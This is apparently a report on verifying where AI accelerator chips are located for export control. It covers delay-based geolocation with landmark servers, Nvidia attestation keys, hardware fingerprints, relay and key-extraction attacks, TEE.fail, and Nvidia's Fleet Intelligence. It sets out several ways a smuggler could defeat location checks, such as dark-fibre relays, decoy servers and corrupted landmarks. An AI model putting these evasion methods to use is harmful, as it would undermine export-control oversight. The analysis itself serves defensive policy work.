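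Chips that are where their owners say they are can produce equally wide ranges, though. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. In 356 milliseconds, a signal in fibre could reach a point 35,600 km away and return, but no two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate but not evidence of smuggling.

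### How a check would run

An implementation memo, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, turns Brass and Aarne's proposal into a procedure. It begins with setting up the landmarks and measuring the delays between them. A check then runs roughly as follows.

1. The owner configures the site's firewall to let the landmarks' messages through.
2. The chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark and identifies itself with a certificate that the manufacturer installed.
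3. That landmark gives the chip's network address to other landmarks within range of its claimed location.
4. Each landmark pings the chip several times, typically 20, and keeps the shortest round-trip time.
5. The landmarks convert these times into distances, sign them and combine them into a region where the chip could be.
6. The verifier repeats the check over hours or days and flags the chip only if the results remain suspicious.

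Sending challenges only from nearby landmarks keeps the traffic manageable. If 500 landmarks each sent 20 pings to every chip at a site with 100,000 chips, the site would receive a billion messages. Ten landmarks would send 20 million.

Landmarks use the shortest reply time because congestion can only slow a reply down, so a chip passes if any one reply is quick enough. If an honest chip had a one in ten chance of meeting the limit on each ping, 20 independent pings would give it an 88% chance of passing. Real pings are not independent, since a busy network may stay busy for an hour. Spreading the checks over several days helps, but not if the chip's traffic always takes a long detour.

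Most accelerators can't run the whole protocol, so an ordinary processor in the same server would manage the connection and pass messages to the accelerator for signing. The accelerator must therefore sign the replies that the landmark times. If those replies were unsigned, the processor could answer immediately while the accelerator was in another country.

### Detours and landmark density

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, because network companies send it along connections they own or have agreements to use. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm and Munich, then back to Stockholm and on to Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic. It travelled 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart. In some countries with less developed networks, even domestic traffic may go abroad and come back, so a chip could seem far from a landmark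 in the next town.

One remedy is to put landmarks where traffic has a short path to them. The memo *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends data centres that connect directly to the internet providers that chip owners use, and warns against those on private networks that add delay. More landmarks would help most near the borders of restricted countries, and the memo singles out Taiwan and South Korea as locations for them. Much of Western Europe, Africa and the Americas is so far from China and Russia that a few landmarks per region might be enough.

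The other remedy is calibration. Landmarks ping each other, and the delays are plotted against the known distances to give a curve of the greatest distance that normally goes with each delay. In the memo's version, about 95% of the measurements fall below the curve. The curve gives smaller circles than fibre speed does because it allows for the usual detours. But it describes normal traffic and is not a physical limit, so a chip with an unusually direct connection can be farther away than the curve indicates.

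Suppose calibration shows that a 20-millisecond reply near Singapore normally comes from within 1,200 km. A chip smuggled to Hainan, 2,000 km away, could also reply in about 20 milliseconds over a direct private line. The calibrated system would then place the chip some 800 km too close, an error the plain fibre calculation would not produce. Added delay could still only make the chip appear farther away.

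### How accurate it is

Published accuracy figures vary widely. IAPS gives a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods, and says recent algorithms reach a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, the method could distinguish countries in most places, but not neighbouring data centres.

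Figures of around 100 km are more common. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a system that tolerates some dishonest landmarks, located devices to within 100 km across much of the area its designers tested. The memo *Location Verification for AI Chips* says this took 450 landmarks in the United States, and that another group achieved similar accuracy in Europe with 80. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 km) and argues that this would identify the right country almost every time. That seems right for a chip in the middle of a large country, but half the estimates would be off by more than 97 km, which is too much for a chip in Gdansk, near Russia's Kaliningrad region.

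Response times can locate a device much more precisely if its owner isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Pinpointing a Computer to Within 690 Meters* (Schneier, 2011) described a refined delay method that came within 690 metres of its target on average, and within 100 metres at best. The method used web servers at nearby universities and businesses as extra landmarks. A regulator could not trust such servers in the same way, since a smuggler might own one.

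For export controls, the average error matters less than how often chips that really are in a given city answer within the time limit, and how often chips over the border can do the same. Both rates depend on local cables and the distance to the border. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open research question how accurate location estimates can be in different regions, especially around countries under export controls.

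### The H100 prototype and the cost

The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team of data-centre security experts has demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. The team used servers on Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The demonstration therefore needed no purpose-built landmark network. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. It showed that an existing chip can take part in the exchange, but a single test can't establish how often chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the check across thousands of sites.

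Technology and semiconductor trade associations make a similar point. They want the method "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it, according to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks. The fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it. A staged rollout would avoid much of this problem. Chip makers could start with a few countries and use the results only to select sites for inspection until the error rates were clear. Nvidia has since built tracking software that also times communication with its own servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

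All the cost estimates are low compared with the value of the chips. Brass and Aarne originally expected to need several dozen landmark servers at most. They estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called these figures extremely tentative. At those rates, forty servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years, which is consistent with their estimate of under $1 million to set up and maintain the system for several years.

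Avellar and Grunewald give higher figures of under $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Transformer attributes the landmark range to an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. The number of landmarks accounts for part of the difference, but the yearly cost per server is also nearly four times the top of the earlier range. The top landmark figure, $12.5 million a year, is only about the price of 23 Nvidia B300 servers. Renting capacity from cloud providers, as the H100 team did, might lower the cost.

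Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, but this method might need only new firmware. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's secret key is already on the chip and that the update would not be much work. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that deployment could take as little as six months. None of these estimates includes the cost of investigating chips that fail.

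### Faster lines

An attacker who wants a distant chip to appear close needs a faster route than the verifier expects. The most accessible is dark fibre, spare optical cable that a company can lease as a private line. It avoids much of the congestion and many of the detours on the public internet. IAPS estimates that a strand costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month for the route from Kaliningrad to Gdansk. A state or a large telecoms company may already have suitable cables. Each reply is tiny, so one line could carry the replies of thousands of chips at a small cost per chip.

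Dark fibre can defeat a calibrated curve, but it can't beat the speed of light in fibre. Microwave or satellite links could beat that limit, but not the speed of light in a vacuum. A limit based on the vacuum speed is therefore safe against all of them, provided the landmarks are close enough for chips in their declared locations to meet it. In the middle of a large permitted country, a limit based on ordinary fibre speed is probably adequate, because a smuggler would have to carry the signal a long way very efficiently to beat it. The verifier can also trace the route that messages take and ask internet providers about it, but a provider might be working with the smuggler.

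Even with better algorithms, response times can't reliably show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. If the permitted site is 20 km from the border, a chip just across the border can answer almost as quickly as one at the site. For such sites, both the memo *Location Verification for AI Chips* and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding signed satellite positioning, which would require an antenna on the building. Inspections are an alternative, and there may be few large data centres so close to a restricted country.

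### Compromised landmarks

A landmark is an ordinary server, and whoever controls it can report any response time they choose. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which an adversary controlling a third of the landmarks shifted a device's estimated position by about 700 km. An attacker could also interfere with a landmark's clock, distort the measurements used for calibration, or flood the landmarks with traffic to prevent them from running tests.

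Landmarks inside a restricted country are the most exposed to tampering, because the state can get physical access to them. Testing whether chips are close to permitted places doesn't require landmarks in restricted countries. Landmarks elsewhere can run their timing software in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that can attest to what it is running. This would make it harder to alter the software unnoticed, but moving the whole server would still make its measurements misleading.

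If one quick reply is enough to clear a chip, a single corrupt landmark can clear any chip, wherever it is. Requiring three landmarks to agree would force an attacker to corrupt three, but an honest chip would then need three landmarks close enough to meet the limit. This is another reason to build more landmarks than the geometry requires. A flood of traffic would only delay the check. Most such attacks last hours, according to the memo *Location Verification for AI Chips*, so the landmarks could repeat their measurements the next day.

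### Chips that are offline

Timing provides no evidence about chips in transit or storage, since they cannot answer. Someone therefore needs to know which chips should be answering. The registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose for return requests could also record each chip's expected location, and the owner would have to report a resale or a chip taken out of use. The regulator could also set a deadline for the first successful check after delivery. If a shipment was diverted, the regulator would learn that it was missing only when the deadline passed.

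A data centre may also keep its chips off the internet for security, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how the method could work there. A landmark inside the building could time the chips over the internal network and write its signed results to a disk for someone to carry out. The verifier would then have to make sure that nobody had moved the landmark, probably by sealing it in place and visiting it from time to time.

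### Locating the key

The distance bound applies to whatever machine signs the reply, so a computer in Singapore with a copy of a chip's private key would pass the test while the chip ran elsewhere. Accomplices with copies of the key near several landmarks could simulate a chip in a place with no machine.

Physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have demonstrated a partial solution that uses quantum particles. Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (2026) describes two verifiers 195 metres apart in a building in Colorado, with the device being tested between them. One verifier sent the device a photon linked to another that it kept. Both verifiers also sent random numbers, which determined how the device should measure its photon. The numbers were timed to reach the claimed position together. Accomplices elsewhere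 could not each have a copy of the photon, because copying it would have disturbed the link that the verifiers were checking.

The verifiers did not have to trust the device's hardware. But the test shows only that some device at the claimed position answered, so a verifier would still need another way to identify the chip. Scott Glancy, a physicist on the team, expects practical use to be more than a decade away.

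## Proving which chip answered: keys, fingerprints, replay and relay

A fast reply shows that something near the landmark answered, but it may not have been the registered chip. Suppose a company in Singapore registers an accelerator, sells it to a buyer in China, and leaves a small computer in the rack to answer the landmark's challenges. The replies arrive within 2 milliseconds because the computer is in Singapore. A machine that answers in place of a missing chip is a decoy, an electronic version of the replica servers in the Supermicro case.

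A decoy can send a reply it recorded earlier, pass each challenge to the real chip and return the answer, or sign the challenge with a copy of the chip's private key. To rule out all of these, the verifier needs a fresh challenge, a time limit and a key that nobody can copy.

### The keys in an Nvidia accelerator

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators, which include the H100 and the B300, have a trusted execution environment called confidential computing. It is meant to let customers run code on a rented machine without the operator being able to read their data. It includes an attestation system that a location check could reuse. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and an H100 and comparing them with the company's patents.

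During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can rewrite the fuses, and only a small security processor inside the GPU can read the key. When the GPU starts up, it combines the fused key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, called the attestation key. The GPU signs reports about itself with this key, and a verifier uses those reports to check the chip.

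1. It collects five certificates, each a signed statement about who holds a particular public key. Two come from the GPU and three from Nvidia's driver software on the server. They form a chain from the attestation key, through the device identity key, up to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
3. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
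4. It requests a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each containing a cryptographic hash (a short digest) of a component such as a piece of firmware.
5. It compares the hashes with reference values from Nvidia.

A location check could do most of this in advance. The chip only has to sign the fresh nonce during the timed exchange, so slow online lookups would not enlarge the circle around the landmark.

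Avellar and Grunewald suggest storing each chip's secret key in a trusted platform module (a dedicated security component) or something similar. If this were a separate part on the server's circuit board, a smuggler could remove the accelerators and leave the module behind as a decoy. Fusing the key into the accelerator itself would prevent this, because the key would leave with the chip.

### Physical attacks outside the threat model

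*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists the attacks the company's design is meant to withstand. These include software attacks, replay and "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device to the connections between components to read passing data. The paper lists two exclusions, sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

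Gu and colleagues cite opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections as an example of a sophisticated attack. They consider this technically difficult and likely to damage the chip permanently, because modern GPUs have densely layered packaging.

The risk of damaging the chip is a bigger obstacle for a smuggler than for a data thief. Anyone who destroys an accelerator to get its key can impersonate it perfectly, but the accelerator no longer works. To profit, a smuggler would have to extract the key without breaking the chip, and repeat this for every chip, since each has its own key.

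*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) argues that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract the keys using laboratory instruments for examining chips. The studies it cites were on other kinds of chip, so they don't establish that this would work on an Nvidia accelerator. But a verifier that relies on the keys needs Nvidia's hardware to withstand an attack that Nvidia does not promise to stop.

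The exclusion of denial of service matters less here, since an owner can always silence a chip by cutting its power.

### Three attacks and their defences

| Attack | How the decoy gets its answer | Main defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | It sends a recorded reply | A fresh, unpredictable nonce | The owner predicts the nonce and has the chip sign it in advance |
| Relay | It passes the challenge to the real chip elsewhere | A time limit | The limit is loose enough to hide the extra journey |
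| Key extraction | It signs with a copy of the chip's key | Hardware that protects the key better, or a fingerprint that replaces it | The attacker defeats the protection or imitates the fingerprint |

A nonce has to be unpredictable as well as new. If an owner could guess next year's challenges, they could have the chip sign all of them before it left the country. Some systems number their messages instead of using nonces. On Nvidia's encrypted link between processor and GPU, each end keeps its own count, so the receiver rejects a repeated message because it has the wrong number.

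A nonce does not prevent a relay, because the real chip receives the new challenge and signs it correctly. The only sign of a relay is the extra delay, which is at least 20 milliseconds over fibre if the decoy is in Singapore and the chip is in Sanya.

A decoy with a copied key can sign any nonce without added delay, so it passes both tests. Nvidia could revoke the key's certificate, but only if someone discovered the theft. A verifier might notice if the diverted chip also answered with the same key from China, but the smuggler could prevent that chip from contacting the landmarks.

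One remedy is to protect the key better, for example with an enclosure that erases it when someone breaks in. The other is to identify the chip by something an attacker can't copy out of it.

### How much delay a relay can hide

A time limit has to allow for the slowest reply an honest chip normally gives. An attacker can use the gap between that limit and the fastest honest reply for a relay. As with the distance bound, each millisecond of that gap corresponds to about 100 km of fibre.

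Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, point out that ordinary replies pass through the server's operating system, its network card and the internet, all of which add variable delays. They propose putting a 5G radio inside the accelerator's package, so that the chip answers a nearby base station directly. A licensed mobile operator would run the base station so that the chip owner doesn't control it.

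In simulation, the gap between the fastest reply and the 99.9th percentile on ordinary 5G, where a device has to wait its turn to transmit, was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 3,900 km. A low-latency 5G service reduced the gap to 2.60 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of 260 km. With that service, the verifier rejected 27% of replies relayed over 150 km of fibre, 99% at 250 km and all of them from 300 km. On ordinary 5G, it rejected only 0.4% of replies relayed over 1,000 km, compared with 0.1% of replies from honest chips.

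Repeated checks can detect relays over shorter distances, because a relayed chip fails slightly more often than an honest one. The proposed rule flags any chip that misses the time limit at least nine times in 1,000 rounds, whereas an honest chip would miss it about once. In the simulated results, the rule flagged all 20 chips relayed over 100 km, 14 of 20 relayed over 50 km, and none of the 20 honest chips.

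An attacker could also set up a false base station next to a smuggled chip. In Rajaraman and colleagues' design, the verifier would check the base station the chip reports against the mobile operator's records. The attacker would then have to route the traffic through a genuine base station, which is again a relay attack. Rajaraman and colleagues have not yet simulated this check.

The simulation assumed favourable conditions. Each base station served one chip, 300 metres away with a clear line of sight and no other traffic, whereas a real accelerator would be inside a metal rack with thousands of others nearby. The design also requires new hardware, so it could not help with chips already sold, and it assumes that nobody can open the package and extract the key.

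### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker can steal some attestation keys with equipment that costs less than $1,000, much of it available second-hand. They used the equipment to observe the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory. They cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a server's owner normally has both.

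The keys they took belonged to the processors and to software running on them:

- From Intel machines that were fully updated and had trusted status, they extracted the provisioning certification key. A processor uses this key to vouch for its attestation keys. With it, the researchers could approve attestation keys of their own and sign any report they liked, including reports about software running with no protection.
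- From AMD machines, they extracted signing keys used by software inside a protected virtual machine. These were not AMD's own attestation keys.
- They took no key from an Nvidia GPU.

The extracted attestation keys were Intel's, not Nvidia's, though press coverage can give a different impression. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the keys "can be used to compromise Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing". This is correct because Nvidia's system depends on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, which customers rely on to confirm which GPU is attached to the protected machine. Once the researchers could forge the processor's reports, they presented a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. They then ran GPU work outside any protection while Nvidia's attestation still passed.

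TEE.fail therefore shows that a valid Nvidia attestation can come from a GPU in a different machine. It reports no attempt to extract the GPU's own device identity key, so it does not establish whether that key can be extracted. An accelerator's main memory is inside its package, so the same approach does not carry over directly.

Whether a stolen Intel key can defeat a location check depends on which component signs. If the landmark accepts a statement from the server's main processor that a particular accelerator is present, a smuggler can use the stolen key to fake that statement. The stolen key doesn't help if the accelerator signs the nonce with its own key and the landmark times that signature. Running a landmark's timing software in a trusted execution environment also gives less assurance if whoever has the server can forge the environment's reports.

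In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that it still considers this type of physical attack out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Intel's position is reasonable for a data centre whose operator guards the machines on its customers' behalf, but it is of little use to an export-control agency that suspects the operator.

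A fix is unlikely soon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not update the memory encryption in existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic. Some services that depend on these environments now check that a processor is in a known, secure data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. For chip tracking, this risks circularity, because a location check may depend on keys whose trustworthiness now depends on location. Avoiding this requires independent evidence, such as a visit to the machine.

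### Recognising a chip without a key

Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a hardware fingerprint, based on small manufacturing differences in how fast a chip's parts work. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would measure and record these differences. The verifier would later ask for another measurement and compare it with the record.

The owner could record a single fixed fingerprint once and replay it forever. Tee and Happel therefore use a seed, a random number that changes the measurement. The manufacturer would run each chip with many seeds before sale, and the verifier would use each seed only once, like a nonce.

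The measurement is a race inside the GPU. An accelerator has many processing units that work in parallel, 132 of them in Nvidia's H200. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) in each unit waits for a short time, then adds one to a shared counter and records the number it finds there. The order in which the units reach the counter depends partly on tiny differences in the hardware. The seed determines which thread takes part and how long it waits, so each seed produces a different race. After many rounds, the recorded numbers from all the units form the fingerprint, a long list *a*₁, *a*₂, and so on. The distance between two fingerprints *a* and *b* is

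*D*(*a*, *b*) = Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

The verifier looks for the registered fingerprint with the smallest distance from the new one.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, running each of two seeds ten times per GPU, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they registered eight runs and tested the other two against them. A single test run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match from a pair of runs raised accuracy to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with 16 seeds on eight GPUs, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

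All 24 chips were the same model, so this is a fair test of telling individual chips apart, but a small one. At 98.8% accuracy, one round of checks on 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,200 of them. The paired-run result is also statistically consistent with an error rate as high as 1.5%. With more chips to choose from, close matches would probably be more common. A verifier could avoid part of this problem by comparing a chip only with its own record, but it would then need a threshold for how close a match has to be.

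Tee and Happel also leave open whether fingerprints stay the same when a chip ages, heats up, loses power or travels. Travel matters especially because the manufacturer would register every chip before shipping it. If the journey changed the fingerprints even slightly, the whole fleet could fail the fingerprint check at once.

Registration would also take time. A chip that the verifier checks once a day for five years needs about 1,800 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, measuring them would take nearly 12 hours before sale. Hourly checks would take almost 12 days. The verifier would also have to keep the recorded fingerprints secret, since a decoy with a copy could look up the right answer. Keys avoid this problem because the verifier stores only public keys.

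An attacker might also try to predict a chip's fingerprint from its earlier answers or simulate the chip on another GPU. Tee and Happel say ruling out these attacks would probably take several rounds of testing by people trying to break the system. They suggest developing many fingerprinting methods and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who had defeated the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check. The manufacturer would still have to run the reserve methods on every chip before sale, because the verifier needs a record to compare with.

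### Why a 2.9-second fingerprint is hard to time

For a location check, the timed reply must include the fingerprint. If the verifier timed a quick response first and requested the fingerprint separately, a decoy in Singapore could give the quick response while the real chip calculated the fingerprint in China and sent it over.

Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas a signature probably takes less than a millisecond. If the run time varied by 1%, the verifier would have to allow 29 milliseconds of slack, enough to hide a relay of about 2,900 km in fibre. A round trip from Singapore to Sanya takes only 20 milliseconds. To keep the slack down to 1 millisecond, or 100 km of relay distance, the verifier would have to know the expected run time to within about 0.03%.

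Tee and Happel recognise the difficulty but report only the approximate length of a run, not how much it varies. The verifier could reduce random variation by averaging many runs. A hundred runs would occupy the chip for about five minutes, which might be acceptable once a month.

Averaging doesn't help if the owner deliberately speeds up the calculation, either by overclocking the chip (running it above its rated speed) or by finding a more efficient method. A chip that finishes 1% early gains 29 milliseconds every time. A relay between Frankfurt and Beijing, which are about 7,800 km apart, adds at least 78 milliseconds over fibre, but a speed-up of less than 3% would hide that delay.

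A much shorter measurement would reduce the problem. If each run took 29 milliseconds, a 1% variation in run time would hide only 29 km of distance. But the method repeats the race over many rounds to separate the chip's characteristics from random noise, so running a hundredth as many rounds would probably make chips harder to tell apart.

For now, fingerprints seem better suited to inspections, where the inspector already knows where the chip is and can wait a few seconds. In the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose, embassy staff with a suitable test server could run a registered seed on the returned chip to check that it is the right one without relying on its label.

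### Topology certificates

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) combines a fingerprint with a distance bound. The method is for customers who want to check that a rented GPU is the advertised model, stays the same machine, and is where the provider says it is. It doesn't need Nvidia's keys, which customers can't access on many rented GPUs.

A small program measures how many clock cycles each processing unit takes to fetch data from different parts of memory. Some routes across the chip are slower than others, so the results form a map of its internal layout. A separate test times messages between the server and computers at known locations. The method summarises the measurements and uses cryptographic hashes to bind the summary to the program code, the settings and the network evidence. Anyone can check the resulting certificate without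 a GPU.

During six hours at full load on an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, the typical variation in the maps was 0.09 clock cycles, and each of 358 successive maps was almost identical to the first. The method also assigned every processing unit to the right chip when Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, but counting the units would have separated these two products, which have 170 and 188. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for distinguishing two chips of the same model. Tee and Happel's test is smaller but harder, and it is more relevant to a decoy made from an identical GPU.

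The maps also showed which type of GPU was answering. The older V100 has a single memory area, the H200 has two halves, and the B200 has two pieces of silicon, with crossings between them adding a delay of 30 clock cycles. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes another way to recognise a GPU's type, using tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic. Either test could expose a cheap decoy substituted for an expensive accelerator, but not a decoy of the same model.

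Alpay and Alpay's first location test, from Sofia in Bulgaria, was imprecise. Thirty landmarks responded, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test ruled out nine of the 11 candidate cities but accepted both Sofia and, wrongly, Reykjavik, about 3,700 km away.

A denser network called RIPE Atlas, made up of measuring devices around the world, did much better:

| GPU | Landmarks used | Radius of the tightest circle | Estimated location's distance from the claimed site | False locations rejected |
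|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | within 44 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | within 270 km | 11 of 11 |

The difference is mainly due to the distance to the nearest landmark. For the B200, that landmark answered in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79 km circle at fibre speed. Alpay and Alpay had to discard a 169th device from that test because it reported an impossibly fast reply from a distant place. Its registered location was presumably wrong. If one quick reply were enough to clear a chip, this error could have cleared one on the wrong continent.

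Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents relay attacks, because a decoy cannot reproduce the real chip's map. This holds only if the timed reply depends on the map, and in their tests it did not. The RIPE Atlas devices timed an ordinary network response that the server sent without involving the GPU. A decoy server in the right city could have answered the timing test and fetched the map from a GPU elsewhere. Hashing both results together shows that nobody has changed them since, but not that they came from the same machine.

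Including the map in the timed reply would bring back the problem with slow measurements. A full snapshot of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, so a 1% variation in that time would hide about 2,500 km of fibre. The map also has no equivalent of Tee and Happel's seeds. It is useful as a fingerprint because it barely changes, so an owner who controls the machine could record and replay it.

Alpay and Alpay say the guarantee is for cooperative hosts, since whoever controls the machine can cut its power or refuse to run the program. That may be enough for a cloud customer, who can stop paying a provider that refuses, but an export regulator would be asking the suspected smuggler to run the test.

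## Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, also relies on the cooperation of whoever runs the machine. Nvidia originally offered it to data centres for managing large numbers of GPUs. On 30 November 2026 the company said that AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it, to help combat smuggling. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to track advanced AI chips sent abroad.

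### How Fleet Intelligence works

The system consists of a small program on each server, called an agent, and a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to Nvidia's technical post of May 2026, the customer installs the agent with standard Linux tools. The agent reads each GPU's temperature, power use, workload and memory errors, along with the state of the server and its network links. It sends this data continuously to the cloud service, which displays it to the customer on a dashboard. The agent can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

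Most of this is ordinary monitoring data. According to Nvidia's description, the GPU signs data only for a separate integrity check, which runs daily or on demand and follows the attestation procedure described earlier. The agent sends the GPU's signed measurements of its firmware and configuration to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which reports a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence.

A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware produced the measurements, but not where the GPU was. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones" by the site where the customer enrolled them. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), Reuters reported in December 2025 that the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers could indicate which country a chip was in. This delay method, described earlier, locates the GPU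 only if the GPU itself answers.

Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, but offers attestation only for the last two. According to Nvidia's installation guide, attestation does not work in confidential-computing mode, so a cloud provider that uses this mode to protect its customers' data cannot use attestation.

Hopper chips can support attestation, since Gu and colleagues studied a working attestation system on an H100, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer it for them. This gap matters because smugglers have dealt in two Hopper chips, the H100 and H200. For these chips, Fleet Intelligence has only unsigned data from a server that the customer controls.

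### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia demonstrated the software privately before announcing it in December 2025. At that point the software was optional, and it could not switch off a chip even if the data showed that someone had smuggled it to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to take part.

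Nvidia made the software generally available for free in May 2026. In early November, it began requiring new cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

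The announcement of 30 November went further. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their hardware for audits by the export-control agency BIS. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia has considerable leverage over these companies because they need its chips. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports him saying that his company would adopt the software if promising to do so helped customers get approval for GPUs.

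Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no published penalties or enforcement procedures. Nvidia also has not specified how it will verify location during audits (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). A signature that the GPU must return within a time limit would be much stronger evidence of location than an address typed in by the customer.

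Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is probably a low single-digit percentage of those in use, or less. Nvidia doesn't publish the total, but 100,000 would be 2% of five million GPUs and 1% of ten million. Nvidia is planning a single American supercomputer, Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, and its own cloud service runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. It would be more useful to know how many of the enrolled GPUs are in countries with a high risk of diversion, but Nvidia has not said.

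Accounts also differ on what Nvidia can see. Jacobs wrote that Nvidia could see chips appearing in forbidden regions. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the tool does not provide data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock on its own. Since the data goes to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, any barrier is probably an access rule rather than a technical limit. Tom's Hardware wrote more cautiously that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

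### A customer who wants to cheat

Suppose a cloud provider in Malaysia buys 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and secretly resells 1,000 of them to China. The simplest way to hide this would be to enrol only the 9,000 it kept. Every GPU on the dashboard would be genuine and in the right place. Someone would discover the missing chips only by comparing the dashboard with a record of the provider's purchases.

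Nvidia may not have that record, because it sells many of its chips through server makers, whose own files can show where the chips were shipped. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said on 30 November that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025. Gigabyte identified that shipment only after the servers had reportedly been found.

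If the provider had enrolled all 10,000 GPUs before selling 1,000 of them, those 1,000 would stop reporting. At the annual replacement rate of about 0.45% mentioned earlier, ordinary faults would account for only about 45 a year, so the loss should stand out. But a provider that sold only 20 chips could plausibly blame faults.

The provider could also send false data, because it has full control of the server and can alter or replace the agent. With Hopper chips, a false agent could report GPUs that aren't there. This is much harder with Blackwell, because an invented GPU has no key to sign the measurements with. The provider could still relay signed measurements from a real GPU in China. Nvidia describes no time limit for the daily integrity check, and without one the check wouldn't reveal the extra distance.

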